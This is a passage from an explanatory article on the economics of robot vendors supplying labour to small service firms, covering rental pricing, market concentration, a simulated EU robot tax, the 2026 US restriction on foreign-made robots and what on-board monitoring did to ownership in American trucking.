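# Robot vendors as suppliers of labour: market power, competition and the future of small service firms

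## What does it mean for a robot vendor to supply labour?

A robot vendor is a company that makes robots, or the software that runs them, and either supplies them to others or puts them to work itself. Its robots scrub floors, patrol car parks, move goods through warehouses and deliver meals. Service firms, many of them small, have long sold this kind of work. A vendor can sell robots to these firms or rent them out by the month, hour or task, an arrangement known as robots as a service. It can also keep the robots and sell the finished work directly to customers. This is called full-service operation, and it makes the vendor a competitor of the firms it might have supplied. If robots come to do most of the work, full-service operation might let a few vendors take over industries that now consist of thousands of small businesses.

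### One cleaning contract, four ways

An office building pays $6,000 a month for cleaning five nights a week. (The contract is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but the robot prices are real.) A small firm does the job with four part-time cleaners, who earn $4,500 in total. Supplies, travel and insurance cost another $900, which leaves the owner $600. The firm owns its vacuum cleaners and mops. If a cleaner falls ill, the firm finds a replacement or risks losing the contract. It deals with the building manager directly, and knowledge about the building, such as which floor needs a second pass after rain, exists only in the staff's memory.

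The same firm could buy a robot floor scrubber. In mid-2026 the American reseller RobotLAB listed one, the CenoBots L3, from $24,000. The firm would then bear the risk that the machine breaks, ages or stands idle if the building changes contractor. It would keep the customer but have weaker control over the operating data (maps, hours run, faults), because a bought robot often still depends on the maker's software and the maker may see what the software records. Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid warehouse robot called Digit, expects even outright buyers to pay about $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*.

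Renting the CenoBots scrubber from RobotLAB costs $809 a month for 36 months, or $29,124 in all. That is about $5,000 more than buying it, but it includes servicing, updates and a loan machine. The supplier owns the robot and shares the risk of failure with the cleaning firm. Compound, a venture investor with stakes in robotics companies, has published a comparison of rental and full service. It says that under rental the vendor is responsible for the device's uptime, and the customer for process and throughput. The supplier therefore has to fix a scrubber that breaks down, but the cleaning firm has to handle the complaint if the scrubber works and the lobby is still dirty. The cleaning firm keeps its clients, but a vendor that maintains and updates rented machines can learn a good deal about how they perform across many firms' buildings, which no single firm can.

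Finally, the vendor can clean the building itself. It owns the robots, employs whatever people the job still needs, and charges the manager for a clean building. If it misses the agreed standard, it pays the penalty. It controls the customer relationship and all the data, and the cleaning firm has no part in the contract. Compound's *Full-Stack Robotics* recommends this model to founders who can raise the money for it. Based on its own judgement rather than direct measurement, the investor scores this model 4 out of 5 for the share of value the vendor keeps, and rental 3. It argues that a vendor who rents out robots supplies a component to customers who control the demand.

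In practice, robot vendors may share the work with platforms and human workers. In spring 2026 the Chinese robot maker X Square began offering home cleaning in Beijing and Shenzhen through 58 Daojia, a household-services platform that takes the bookings. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes a 56-year-old cleaner scrubbing the floor while the robot folded trousers and an X Square engineer stood by. The Belt and Road News Network reported that X Square also collects data, with the robot uploading anonymised records of what it perceived and did to a training platform after each task. In San Francisco, the start-up Tau Robotics sells cleaning by humanoid robots directly to households. According to 金融界's *人形机器人家政清洁服务走入现实，每小时 30 美元* (2026), a person in a control room usually steers the robot with help from AI, so households are still paying partly for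 human labour.

### What robot labour costs

Some published prices are what customers pay, while others are targets or figures from press reports. The X Square price below comes from *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen* (Hu, 2026), and the outlet that published the article placed an order. Compound does not date most of the entries in its list, and some describe early pilots.

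| Work | Robot or vendor | Price | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor scrubbing | CenoBots L3 | $809 a month | Reseller's list price, mid-2026 | RobotLAB |
| Security patrol | Knightscope | $3,700 to over $8,300 a month | From filings and product pages | Compound |
| Warehouse work | Agility Digit v5 | $8,500 a month plus $25,000 to deploy | Company's illustrative rate, September 2026 | Crowe |
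| Warehouse work | Agility Digit, earlier pilots | $30 an hour | Press report of a pilot rate | Compound |
| Factory and warehouse work | Figure 01 | $10 to $15 an hour | Press report of a target | Compound |
| Hospital deliveries | Diligent Moxi | $14 an hour working, $2 on standby | Example from one hospital group | Compound |
| Home cleaning | Tau Robotics | $30 an hour | Announced price, August 2026 | 金融界 |
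| Home cleaning | X Square | 148 yuan ($21.80) for three hours | Price charged, May 2026 | Hu |
| Weeding | FarmWise | $100 to $600 an acre | Press report | Compound |

Hourly costs are especially hard to compare. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary written with the investor Navin Chaddha, attributes the spread to what each estimate leaves out. The $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software, network and maintenance but not the robot itself. Figures above $35 come from early industrial deployments. Much of the remaining difference comes from hours of use, since the monthly fee is the same whether the robot works one shift or three. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's reading of the company's stock-market filing, puts the cost of a rented Digit robot at about $49 an hour on a single shift, compared with $24 to $28 for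 a warehouse worker, including either taxes and benefits or an agency's fee. The costs are equal at 300 to 350 hours a month, or roughly two shifts, if the robot keeps up with the worker. Minevich cites a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one person.

The X Square price is a poor guide to the cost of providing the service. It matches the price of an ordinary cleaner on the same platform, yet Hu's outlet watched the robot spend six minutes arranging four books with a human safety supervisor present, and AFP calls such services largely a data-gathering exercise. Daily rental prices for humanoids are even less informative about labour. PYMNTS's *Consumers Won't Buy Robots. They'll Rent Them* reports a European price from €899 a day, with customers renting the robots for galas, trade shows and shop promotions.

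Renting moves the burden of finding capital from the user to the vendor, and the size of that burden varies a lot. *Renting robots, by the month* (Liu, 2026) reports that a Chinese maker of household robots charges 3,000 yuan a month for a machine that costs more than 20,000 yuan to build, so about seven months of rent cover the build. A patrol robot described by Shenzhen Government Online costs over 300,000 yuan and rents for "several thousand" a month. If that means less than 10,000 yuan, its maker needs more than two and a half years to recover the cost. Renting appeals to small firms because they avoid the purchase price, and because the provider typically also carries the insurance and the regulatory filings, as speakers noted at an industry panel (Banasik, 2019, *Companies buy services rather than robots through RaaS, say Robotics Summit panelists*).

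Agility's accounts suggest one way to tell when renting out a machine becomes supplying labour. A lease gives the customer control of a particular machine, and Agility decided that its rental contracts do not. On Sankar's reading of the filing, the customer pays for a working Digit, and Agility can supply any unit. This is close to what a staffing agency sells. But the flat monthly fee is unlike a wage because the customer also pays for idle hours. Moxi's split rate is closer to a wage, while a price per acre or per cleaned flat does not depend on hours at all.

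### The economics of the cleaning contract

The robot vendor is *upstream* of the cleaning firm because it supplies an input, and the firm is *downstream* because it uses that input to serve the final customer. If the vendor does the cleaning itself, one company does both jobs, which economists call *vertical integration*.

Suppose the rented scrubber saves the firm 60 hours of work a month at $20 an hour, or $1,200. After paying $809 in rent, the firm is $391 better off. If several vendors offer similar scrubbers, none can charge much more than $809, because the firm would switch. A vendor without rivals could charge nearly $1,200. *Market power* is this ability to hold prices above cost, or worsen the terms, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable.

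*Concentration* describes how much of a market the largest firms hold. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Four vendors with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A hundred cleaning firms of equal size give 100, and a monopoly gives 10,000. A high index is a reason to look for market power but doesn't prove it, since two vendors with near-identical scrubbers may undercut each other until neither earns much. The index also depends on how one defines the market, and would differ between all robots, cleaning robots and scrubbers that fit a small office.

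The *markup* is the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. By Sankar's tally of Agility's assumptions, a Digit would cost about $240,000 to build, install and service over five years. Renting it out for that time would bring in $535,000, a markup of about 2.2, and selling it outright would bring in $400,000, a markup of about 1.7. These ratios don't measure market power, because the revenue above cost also has to pay for research, and the rental price must also cover the years of waiting for the money and the risk that a customer leaves when the contract ends. Agility has not yet achieved these markups. In 2025 its cost of goods sold was two and a half times its net sales.

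A *switching cost* is the money, time or data a customer loses, or the retraining it needs, when it changes supplier. The warehouse-robot maker Brightpick charges an upfront fee of $1,000 per robot, with a minimum of $70,000, for design, installation and a connection to the customer's warehouse software. A customer who moved to another maker would probably have to pay for much of that work again. The minimum also makes the fee per robot highest for small sites, since a customer with ten robots pays $7,000 for each.

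### Four claims that can each fail

The argument that vendors will absorb service industries needs four things to be true.

A robot vendor can dictate terms to a cleaning firm only if supply is concentrated, so that the firm has few comparable machines to choose from. RobotLAB's cleaning page alone lists 19 robots from several makers, so the market does not look like a monopoly. Supply of general-purpose robots may be more concentrated if only a few companies can build the software that lets a robot work in an unfamiliar room.

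Robots also have to replace most of a service firm's labour. The scrubber in the example displaces $1,200 of a $4,500 wage bill, so even a monopolist could charge no more than $1,200 for it on this contract. If robots did all the work, the ceiling would rise to $4,500, and the vendor would control most of what the building pays for. If they only clean floors, their makers will matter to the cleaning industry about as much as vacuum cleaner makers do. Household robots still have far to go. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reports that Figure AI's Helix 2.5 completed 56 percent of its tasks across 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. The technology is changing quickly, though, so this result is a poor guide to what robots will eventually be able to do.

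Vendors must also gain by serving final customers themselves. Compound thinks the best of them will, and Knightscope, which rents out patrol robots, has bought a guard company. But a cleaning business also needs salespeople, supervisors and someone to clean the stairs, and Compound itself identifies fundraising as the limit on the model. A vendor with enough market power might do just as well by raising the rent on its robots instead of serving final customers directly.

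Lastly, independent firms must be unable to get robots on comparable terms. A vendor that also sells cleaning could refuse to supply its rivals, charge them more or send them older models, a practice called *foreclosure*. It would lose rental income, and its rivals could turn to another maker if there is one. For now some vendors are seeking service firms as customers. CleanLink's *Flagship Extends Floor Care Program Partnership* reports that Flagship Aviation Services, which cleans airports, has expanded from 100 to over 200 robots since 2024 in a partnership with SoftBank Robotics.

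Even if each of the four claims is likely, it may be unlikely that all four are true. If each had a 60 percent chance and they were independent, all four would be true about 13 percent of the time. The true figure should be higher than this calculation gives, because a market with few vendors makes bad terms more likely. Small firms can also suffer if only some of the claims are true.

### Vanishing, squeezed or multiplying

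In the full version of the argument, small service firms disappear. Building managers, for example, sign with the robot vendor instead of a cleaning firm, and the cleaning firm closes after losing enough accounts.

A firm can also survive but gain almost nothing from using robots. It still operates under its own name and answers for the quality of the cleaning, but if the vendor raises the rent to $1,190, a robot that saves $1,200 leaves the owner only $10 better off. This outcome requires concentrated supply and robots that do a useful amount of the work, but the vendor doesn't have to clean any buildings itself. It is easy to misdiagnose because competition can also leave the firm with a thin margin. If vendors compete with each other and cleaning firms do too, the $391 saving goes to the building manager as a lower price.

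Small firms may instead multiply, because anyone who can find customers can rent the labour. Gatsby, which launched in San Francisco in May 2026, charges $150 to clean an apartment with a humanoid but makes no robots of its own. Hart describes it as a platform that can use different makers' hardware. Demand may also grow, as Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, expects many of the company's first customers to be people who had no cleaner before. But vendors could still squeeze these firms, even if there are more of them. A newcomer whose only asset is a rented robot can offer little that other newcomers can't, and if they all rent from the same vendor, it can raise the rent on all of them.

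## How few companies supply robots?

Industrial robots, the programmable arms that weld, paint and pack goods in factories, have been on sale for decades. Cleaning and delivery robots are much newer, so the industrial market is the best evidence of how concentrated a mature robot industry can become.

### Industrial robots

No dataset listed the companies that sell industrial robots and the countries they operate in, so Leone built one for *Global Robots* (2024). The industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), had 26 members that made and sold robots. Leone picked the ten that business magazines consistently named as leaders and took their accounts from a commercial database. He then wrote a program to read the branch listings on the companies' websites, which gave him 603 sales branches worldwide.

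By Leone's count, four companies (ABB, Fanuc, Kuka and Yaskawa) had about 54 percent of world sales in 2021, and all ten companies he counted had about 90 percent. None of them has its headquarters in China. The shares are rough because Leone used each company's total turnover, as the accounts don't separate robots from other products. He argues that automation is these companies' main business, but that is doubtful for ABB, which also makes electrical equipment and has revenue of about $32 billion in his table. Still, an earlier estimate he cites, by Leigh and Kraft, also gives four companies more than half of sales, so the general picture is probably right.

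A single country usually has fewer robot sellers than the world does, because sellers need people near their customers. An arm on its own is of little use to a factory. Someone has to choose the right one, adapt it to the task, install it and keep it running. This work, called integration, makes up about two-thirds of the price users pay. Sellers can ship arms, but to provide integration they have to open branches or sign up franchises wherever they want to do business. Kuka had done so in 41 of the 45 countries Leone studied, and Fanuc in only 16. Sellers were also less likely to enter countries far from their headquarters.

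The average country had about five of the ten sellers and a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,400, above the 2,500 threshold that American competition authorities then used for highly concentrated markets. However, Leone measured local shares by counting branches and left out every seller beyond the top ten, so the true index is probably lower in countries where smaller makers do well.

To work out what this concentration does to prices, Leone built a model in which a seller's markup depends on its local market share, *s*. A second number, σ, measures how readily buyers swap one brand for another. If a seller raises its price by 1 percent, it loses ε percent of its sales, where

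ε = σ − (σ − 1)*s*,

and the most profitable markup is ε ÷ (ε − 1). Leone estimates σ at 3.84. A seller with 17 percent of the market then charges about 1.42 times its cost, and a seller with half the market would charge 1.70 times. He doesn't observe these markups directly, and his margin of error for σ is wide: for the seller with 17 percent, it allows anything from about 1.2 to 1.6.

### What a robot tax does when sellers can leave

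In 2017 the European Parliament debated and rejected a tax on robots meant to protect workers. Leone used his model to simulate a 5 percent tax across the EU, paid by the firms that use robots. He ran the simulation once with the sellers' markups and locations fixed, as in earlier studies, and once with sellers free to change their markups or leave.

| Change in the average EU market | Sellers cannot respond | Sellers respond |
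|---|---|---|
| Number of robot sellers | 0 | −2.3% |
| Average markup | 0 | +0.2% |
| Robot price | +5.2% | +5.5% |
| Robots in use | −4.9% | −5.7% |
| Output | −1.8% | −2.4% |
| Welfare of routine workers | +3.3% | +3.0% |
| Welfare of other workers | −1.6% | −2.3% |

The tax shrinks the market, so some sellers can no longer cover the fixed cost of selling there. The remaining sellers gain market share and raise their markups. Asian sellers withdraw more than European ones, so the tax is mildly protectionist. Leone puts the overall amplification at about 20 percent. His earlier draft put it at about 40 percent, so the size depends heavily on his model setup. The direction of the effect has been more consistent, and Leone's 2026 revision reaches the same conclusion.

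He also simulated more competition. Cutting the cost of entering each market by a quarter lowered markups and prices, but routine workers were worse off because they had to compete with cheaper robots. Adding a new leading seller headquartered in China lowered prices further, and both groups of workers gained, though non-routine workers gained more.

Leone's results for workers don't carry over to cleaning or security. He counts everyone in farming and manufacturing as routine and everyone in services as non-routine, on the grounds that service businesses use no industrial robots, so a cleaner in his model gains when robots get cheaper. That assumption is reasonable for welding arms but wrong for floor-scrubbing machines. His account of the sellers does carry over. If entering a local market has a large fixed cost, a policy that shrinks the market can leave buyers with fewer suppliers and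 higher prices, even if nobody intended it to affect competition.

According to the website Live in the Future, Chinese makers' share of their home market for industrial robots rose from roughly 28 percent to 57 percent in the decade to 2024. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) still gives Japanese and European firms about 85 percent of the market for traditional industrial robots, which leaves only 15 percent for everyone else. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) puts China's share of the robots now working in the world's factories at 43 percent. If China also buys about that share of new robots, Chinese makers' home sales alone are about a quarter of the world market. The foundation's figure may be lower because it measures sales by value, which would favour expensive Japanese and European machines. It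 also treats the cheaper collaborative robots, where China is stronger, as a separate category.

### Humanoids and service robots

Chinese companies already dominate the supply of humanoid robots. Vendors shipped about 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and Chinese companies accounted for roughly 95 percent of them, according to estimates by the market research firm IDC reported in Ganglani (2026), *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*. Two months earlier IDC had put the Chinese share at 82 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain.

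Most of China's many humanoid makers are small. Of about 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, Unitree and AGIBOT shipped more than 5,000 each, while American companies such as Tesla and Figure AI shipped a few hundred each at most, according to Fortune's *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (2026). Unitree and AGIBOT's shares, about a third each, alone contribute about 2,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If IDC's higher total of 18,500 is right, they contribute only about 1,460. Humanoid Guide's *US humanoid robot ban aims at China's robotics lead* cites an estimate that the six Chinese companies in the world's top ten together shipped nearly 11,600, which would leave fewer than 1,600 for the other four.

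Household cleaning robots also come mostly from Chinese brands, led by companies such as Roborock and Dreame. The American pioneer iRobot, maker of the Roomba, went bankrupt partly because of Chinese competition, and its Chinese supplier bought it.

A service firm that rents a robot, however, needs a machine that is legal in its country and someone nearby who can repair it. Dozens of makers in Shenzhen are no help to a cleaning firm in Ohio if none of them has a dealer there. World concentration can therefore be low while most local markets have only a few sellers, as with industrial arms. A few companies can also dominate world sales and still compete fiercely in every country. The American humanoid industry has only three major companies, Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla, according to *While China floods the humanoid market, America's top three are quietly building patent moats* (Liao,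 2026). If American buyers could get humanoids only from those three, and each had an equal share, the index would be 3,333, close to Leone's average for industrial arms.

### The American restriction of July 2026

The United States took a step in that direction on 28 July 2026. Its communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), put new "foreign-produced" mobile robots on the Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers a security risk (FCC, 2026). Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone may import or sell them, and new models of listed equipment can't get it. A group of national security agencies had found that the robots could be used to spy on Americans, come under an attacker's remote control or leave the country dependent on foreign supplies, and the law required the commission to follow that finding.

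The rule covers many more robots than the humanoids that news coverage focused on. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the definition. The device must move on the ground and work at a distance from its human operator. Together with any docking station, it must weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg). It must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection. Robot vacuum cleaners, commercial floor scrubbers, patrol robots and pavement delivery robots all fit this definition. Fixed factory arms, drones, connected cars, underwater vehicles and certain medical and mobility devices are exempt.

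"Foreign-produced" refers to where the robot is made, whatever the nationality of the company. To count as domestic, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and American parts must make up more than 65 percent of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. The parts rule generally doesn't apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products, so a standard robot built in Ohio from Chinese motors might still qualify.

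Models that already had approval can stay on sale, and the FCC's fact sheet says the rule doesn't affect robots people already own or purchases by the federal government. Approved models can receive software updates until at least January 2029, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns that even minor hardware changes may need new approval. The main risk is therefore to the next version of a product. A cleaning firm could keep renting a foreign-made scrubber approved in 2025 but might not be able to get its successor.

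There are two ways around the rule. A maker can apply to the Department of War for conditional approval, which requires a dated plan to move production to the United States. Morrison Foerster thinks that a company relying heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to get it. Users can also ask for a waiver. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC granted the first waiver for hardware changes to an approved robot. It went to the chip maker Intel, which had argued that its factory vehicles were essential to American chip production and had no domestic alternative. A small cleaning company would struggle to make a similar argument.

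IDC modelled what would happen if the rule stayed in force until 2030. In IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026), all three kinds of robot it follows closely fall behind the firm's earlier forecast for the American market:

| Kind of robot | Shortfall in 2027 | Shortfall in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning | 4% | 18% |
| Professional and commercial | 29% | 43% |
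| Humanoid | 41% | 58% |

Lost revenue across the three totals more than $6 billion between 2026 and 2030. IDC calls this its worst case, and it depends on IDC's guesses about how long makers can keep old models attractive. Humanoids are affected most because American companies don't yet make them in large numbers (IDC expects them to do so only at the end of 2028) and because they depend on China for motors, batteries and rare earths. The middle row matters more to service firms because it covers the machines they use now.

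The restriction probably makes the American market more concentrated than it would otherwise have been. Chinese humanoids often cost half as much as American ones, or less, and an analyst quoted by Fortune expects the restriction to shield American developers from price competition. IDC expects Chinese vendors to put more effort into Europe, so cleaning firms there may have more robots to choose from while American firms have fewer.

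### SoftBank, ABB and robot data

China has intervened as well. In 2025 ABB agreed to sell its robotics division to SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, for $5.375 billion. (That is about a sixth of the yearly revenue Leone's data gives for ABB as a whole, another sign that his figures overstate its robot business.) SoftBank learned on 4 November 2026 that China's office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the purchase of ABB's robotics business in China. The authorities were worried that robot data would go overseas and help train AI models, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wessling's *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics* (2026). Neither company has said what will happen to the rest of the deal, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026).

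The sale would have changed the owner of one of the four big sellers without removing it from the market, so it would have had little effect on concentration in industrial arms. The reported reason for blocking it suggests that at least one government considers the data from working robots valuable enough to stop a multibillion-dollar deal.

### How much is a bigger fleet worth?

Data from working robots could leave the market with fewer vendors. A vendor with many robots at work collects more recordings of doors, spills and awkward furniture. It uses them to train better software, which wins it more customers and therefore more recordings. If this effect is strong enough, the vendor with the largest fleet increases its lead until its competitors leave the market.

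The strength of a vendor's data advantage depends on how quickly the returns to more data diminish. The error rates of machine-learning systems often fall as a power of the amount of training data. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the power is −0.3 for robots, so ten times as much data halves the error rate. A vendor with 10,000 robots might then fail at 10 percent of its tasks while a rival with 1,000 fails at 20 percent, a difference customers would notice. If both fleets grow a hundredfold, the failure rates fall to 2.5 and 5 percent. The leader still has ten times the data, but the gap in failure rates has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

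Whether customers still care at that point depends on how serious a failure is. If the robot leaves a cushion on the floor, 5 percent may be good enough, and the smaller vendor can compete on price. But if every failure means sending a technician across the city, the smaller vendor pays for twice as many trips, however good both robots become. Diminishing returns therefore weaken the argument for a data monopoly most in cheap work where failures do little harm, such as tidying and floor cleaning, and less in security or care.

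The variety of a vendor's data matters as well as the amount. A floor-scrubbing robot's thousandth night in the same lobby probably adds little useful data beyond that from the first few weeks, but its first night in an unfamiliar hospital may add a lot. A vendor with robots in 200 varied buildings could be better placed to improve its software than one with 2,000 robots in identical warehouses.

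### Other reasons the number of suppliers might fall or rise

Developing a general-purpose robot takes years of spending before there is much to sell, which favours companies with patient investors. BSIC, a student investment club, counted $10.3 billion of venture funding in over 450 rounds, against about 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025. Figure AI alone raised $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion after shipping only 150 commercial units. Money on that scale could let a few companies sell below cost until their rivals close, but for now it also funds hundreds of newcomers, at an average of about $23 million a round. CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls estimates of future demand inherently speculative. If investors lose patience, many start-ups couldn't survive long on sales alone.

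Repair and installation favour established companies more reliably. ABI Research, a market research firm, finds that most robot projects fail during integration and expansion, after the customer has bought the machines, and that engineers who can do this work are in short supply. IDC's *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026) advises buyers of warehouse robots to give more weight to the vendor's stability and long-term service plans than to the price of the hardware. That is sensible advice for each buyer, but it puts new vendors at a disadvantage because they can't show a record of stability or long-term service.

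However, hardware is getting cheaper, and a newcomer doesn't have to invent all of it. The Foundation for American Innovation found that makers of industrial robots can usually buy the major components from American, Japanese or European suppliers, though Chinese parts cost much less. IDC is more pessimistic about humanoids, but the two views are compatible. Alternatives to Chinese parts may exist and still be too expensive or too scarce for a company trying to build thousands of robots.

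Software may become easier to get as well. Some developers publish the weights (the learned numbers) of their robot-control models, so any maker can download and adapt them. General-purpose language models can now control robots. If they become reliable enough for paid work, a small robot maker could rent a model from one of several AI companies, and a rival's private cleaning data would be less of an advantage. IDC also expects foreign makers that want to stay in the United States to work more with independent American software companies. The scrubber maker Tennant already runs its machines on software from one such company, Brain Corp. Independent software suppliers help new hardware makers, but they can also hide concentration, because a dealer's page with 19 cleaning robots offers less choice than it seems to if most of them run on the same software.

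### Which layer is scarcest?

A working robot needs a machine, a model to control it, chips to run the model, and people to install and repair it. If only one company supplies any one of these, it has power over the suppliers of the rest, however much those suppliers compete.

Chips are by far the most concentrated stage of the AI supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each stage, and the results can be compared with the robot figures above. American authorities now treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

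| Layer | Index | What the shares count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI models | 1,150 | Usage | Akimitsu |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Cloud platforms | Akimitsu |
| Humanoid robots, 2025 | At least about 2,200 | Robots shipped worldwide | Calculated from Fortune |
| Industrial robots, average country | 3,400 | Sales branches of ten companies | Leone |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Three suppliers | Akimitsu |
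| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | Production | Akimitsu |
| Machines for printing leading-edge chips | 10,000 | One supplier | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu studied the chips in AI data centres, and a floor scrubber can run on much simpler ones. Even for robots that need the best chips, he points out that an input's price matters little when it is a small part of the final cost, and that the main danger is losing the supply altogether. A chip shortage would affect every robot vendor and make robots scarce, but it wouldn't give a vendor an advantage over the cleaning firms it supplies unless that vendor had chips its competitors couldn't get.

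For a small service firm today, the scarcest layer is probably the service network. Several makers sell simple cleaning robots, but a firm can use only those that someone nearby can set up and repair, and the shortage of engineers that ABI Research reports suggests that few people can do this. This scarcity is local, and a robot vendor doesn't have to own the network. About 35 percent of the sales branches whose owners Leone could identify were franchises. A cleaning company with a good technician could do some of this work itself.

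The control model is the layer most likely to become scarce later. No vendor yet has one that handles unfamiliar homes reliably, as Figure's 56 percent success rate shows, so nobody can charge a monopoly price for it. If one company builds a reliable model years before the others and keeps it to itself, service firms will have to accept that company's terms. If several companies build one at about the same time, or a good model becomes free to download, the market for control models could become as competitive as the market for general AI models is now.

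## Why are service businesses small, and would robots change that?

Far more firms might rent these robots than make them. In 2022 the United States had 62,970 cleaning firms, 89 percent of them with 20 or fewer employees, according to CleanLink's *Commercial Cleaning by Numbers*. FMCSA (2025), the federal regulator of truck and bus safety, oversees more than 800,000 active carriers. Just over half of registered carriers have a single truck and 91.5 percent have ten or fewer, according to industry figures in FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025 Overview* (2025). These shares are rough, since the previous year's edition put them at 66 and 99.5 percent.

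Many service businesses have no employees. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30.4 million businesses without employees across the whole economy in 2023, with revenue of nearly $1.8 trillion, or an average of about $59,000 each before expenses. In the official category that includes cleaning, guarding and waste collection, about 88 percent of small businesses have no employees, according to census figures in the Upstate Business Journal.

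The number of one-person businesses is a poor measure of how many people work independently. The Gig Economy Data Hub reports that the number in transport and warehousing rose from 1.5 million in 2015 to 4 million in 2023. Taxi and limousine services added nearly 122,000 in 2023 alone, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025). Many of these are probably ride-hailing drivers, who count as separate businesses for tax purposes but get their customers from a platform.

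The 294 American cleaning firms with 500 or more staff make up less than half a percent of the country's cleaning firms but employ 43 percent of the industry's workers. Robots would therefore enter an industry that already has some very large firms, and the puzzle is why those firms haven't taken the rest of the work.

### Supervision and on-board computers

Service businesses are small partly because scattered workers are expensive to supervise. The owner of a cleaning firm can visit only a few buildings a night. To clean more, the firm needs supervisors, and a salaried supervisor has less reason to work hard than an owner who keeps the profit. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, puts the limit in its industry at eight to 15 trucks, after which the owner can no longer keep track of every truck, conversation and inspection.

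A robot that records its own work should raise that limit. Its log can show that it covered the third floor at 2 a.m., but the log is weaker evidence that the floor is clean and doesn't include the human cleaners' work.

American trucking went through a similar change around 1990, when carriers began to install on-board computers. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, studied how this affected who owned the trucks. Some drivers own their trucks, and others drive company trucks. A company driver may speed and then take a long break. The speeding wears out the truck, and the company used to have little way of knowing about it. A driver who owns the truck pays for the wear and so takes more care. But an owner can also refuse a load, which makes it harder for the company's dispatcher to arrange profitable return trips. The simplest on-board computer cost about $500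 and recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use. Baker and Hubbard expected it to make company-owned trucks more attractive, especially on long hauls, where drivers have more chance to make up time by speeding.

They used government surveys covering 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. Hardly any trucks had the computers in 1987, but about a fifth did by 1992. Over the same period, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent. To see whether the two changes were connected, they sorted the trucks into narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans based in California. Driver ownership fell most in the segments that adopted the computers fastest. Their main estimate links slightly more than a quarter of the overall fall to the computers. A second method, which used only differences in adoption due to cargo type, puts the computers'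 contribution at about half.

The evidence is good but has weak spots. The main estimate uses only the 426 segments, out of 3,676, that had both kinds of driver in both years. A simpler calculation across all the segments finds no clear effect, though nearly half of them had no owner-drivers at the start, so the share of owner-drivers there couldn't fall. The estimate for short hauls has the opposite sign, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias in the method. Their fuel data support the main result. Trucks with computers got more miles per gallon, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for owners, as expected if monitoring changed how people drove.

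A cleaning contractor with robots in 40 buildings would gain in much the same way as those trucking companies, because cheap records would let it run more sites without an owner at each. The trucking case is therefore evidence that robots could make service firms larger. It is weaker evidence about robot vendors, because ownership of the trucks shifted to haulage companies, not to the makers of trucks or computers. Small-scale trucking also survived monitoring, and one-truck carriers are still the most common kind more than three decades later.

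Easier monitoring could also lead customers to do the work themselves. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard (2003) studied whether shippers used their own trucks or hired a carrier. They found that the monitoring features of on-board computers favoured the shipper's own trucks, while features that helped match trucks to loads favoured hired carriers. By the same logic, a building manager who can check a robot scrubber's log might run the machine without a contractor. But if a robot can move between buildings at short notice, a contractor with many customers can keep it busier than one building could.

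### Who knows the building?

Cleaning firms also depend on knowledge that is hard to pass on, such as which floor needs a second pass after rain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI will make such knowledge easier to transfer and so favour larger, more centralised firms. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can gather all the local facts needed for good decisions. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, and its results depend on who owns the assets the managers use. A manager who owns the shop keeps it if relations with headquarters break down, and so has more reason to put effort into it.

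If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the model always favours local ownership. Once the knowledge can move to headquarters, central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both sites jointly, and α is the fraction of that effort's value the manager could realise without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever joint direction raises the value of effort by more than 60 percent. It may also be better below that level, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

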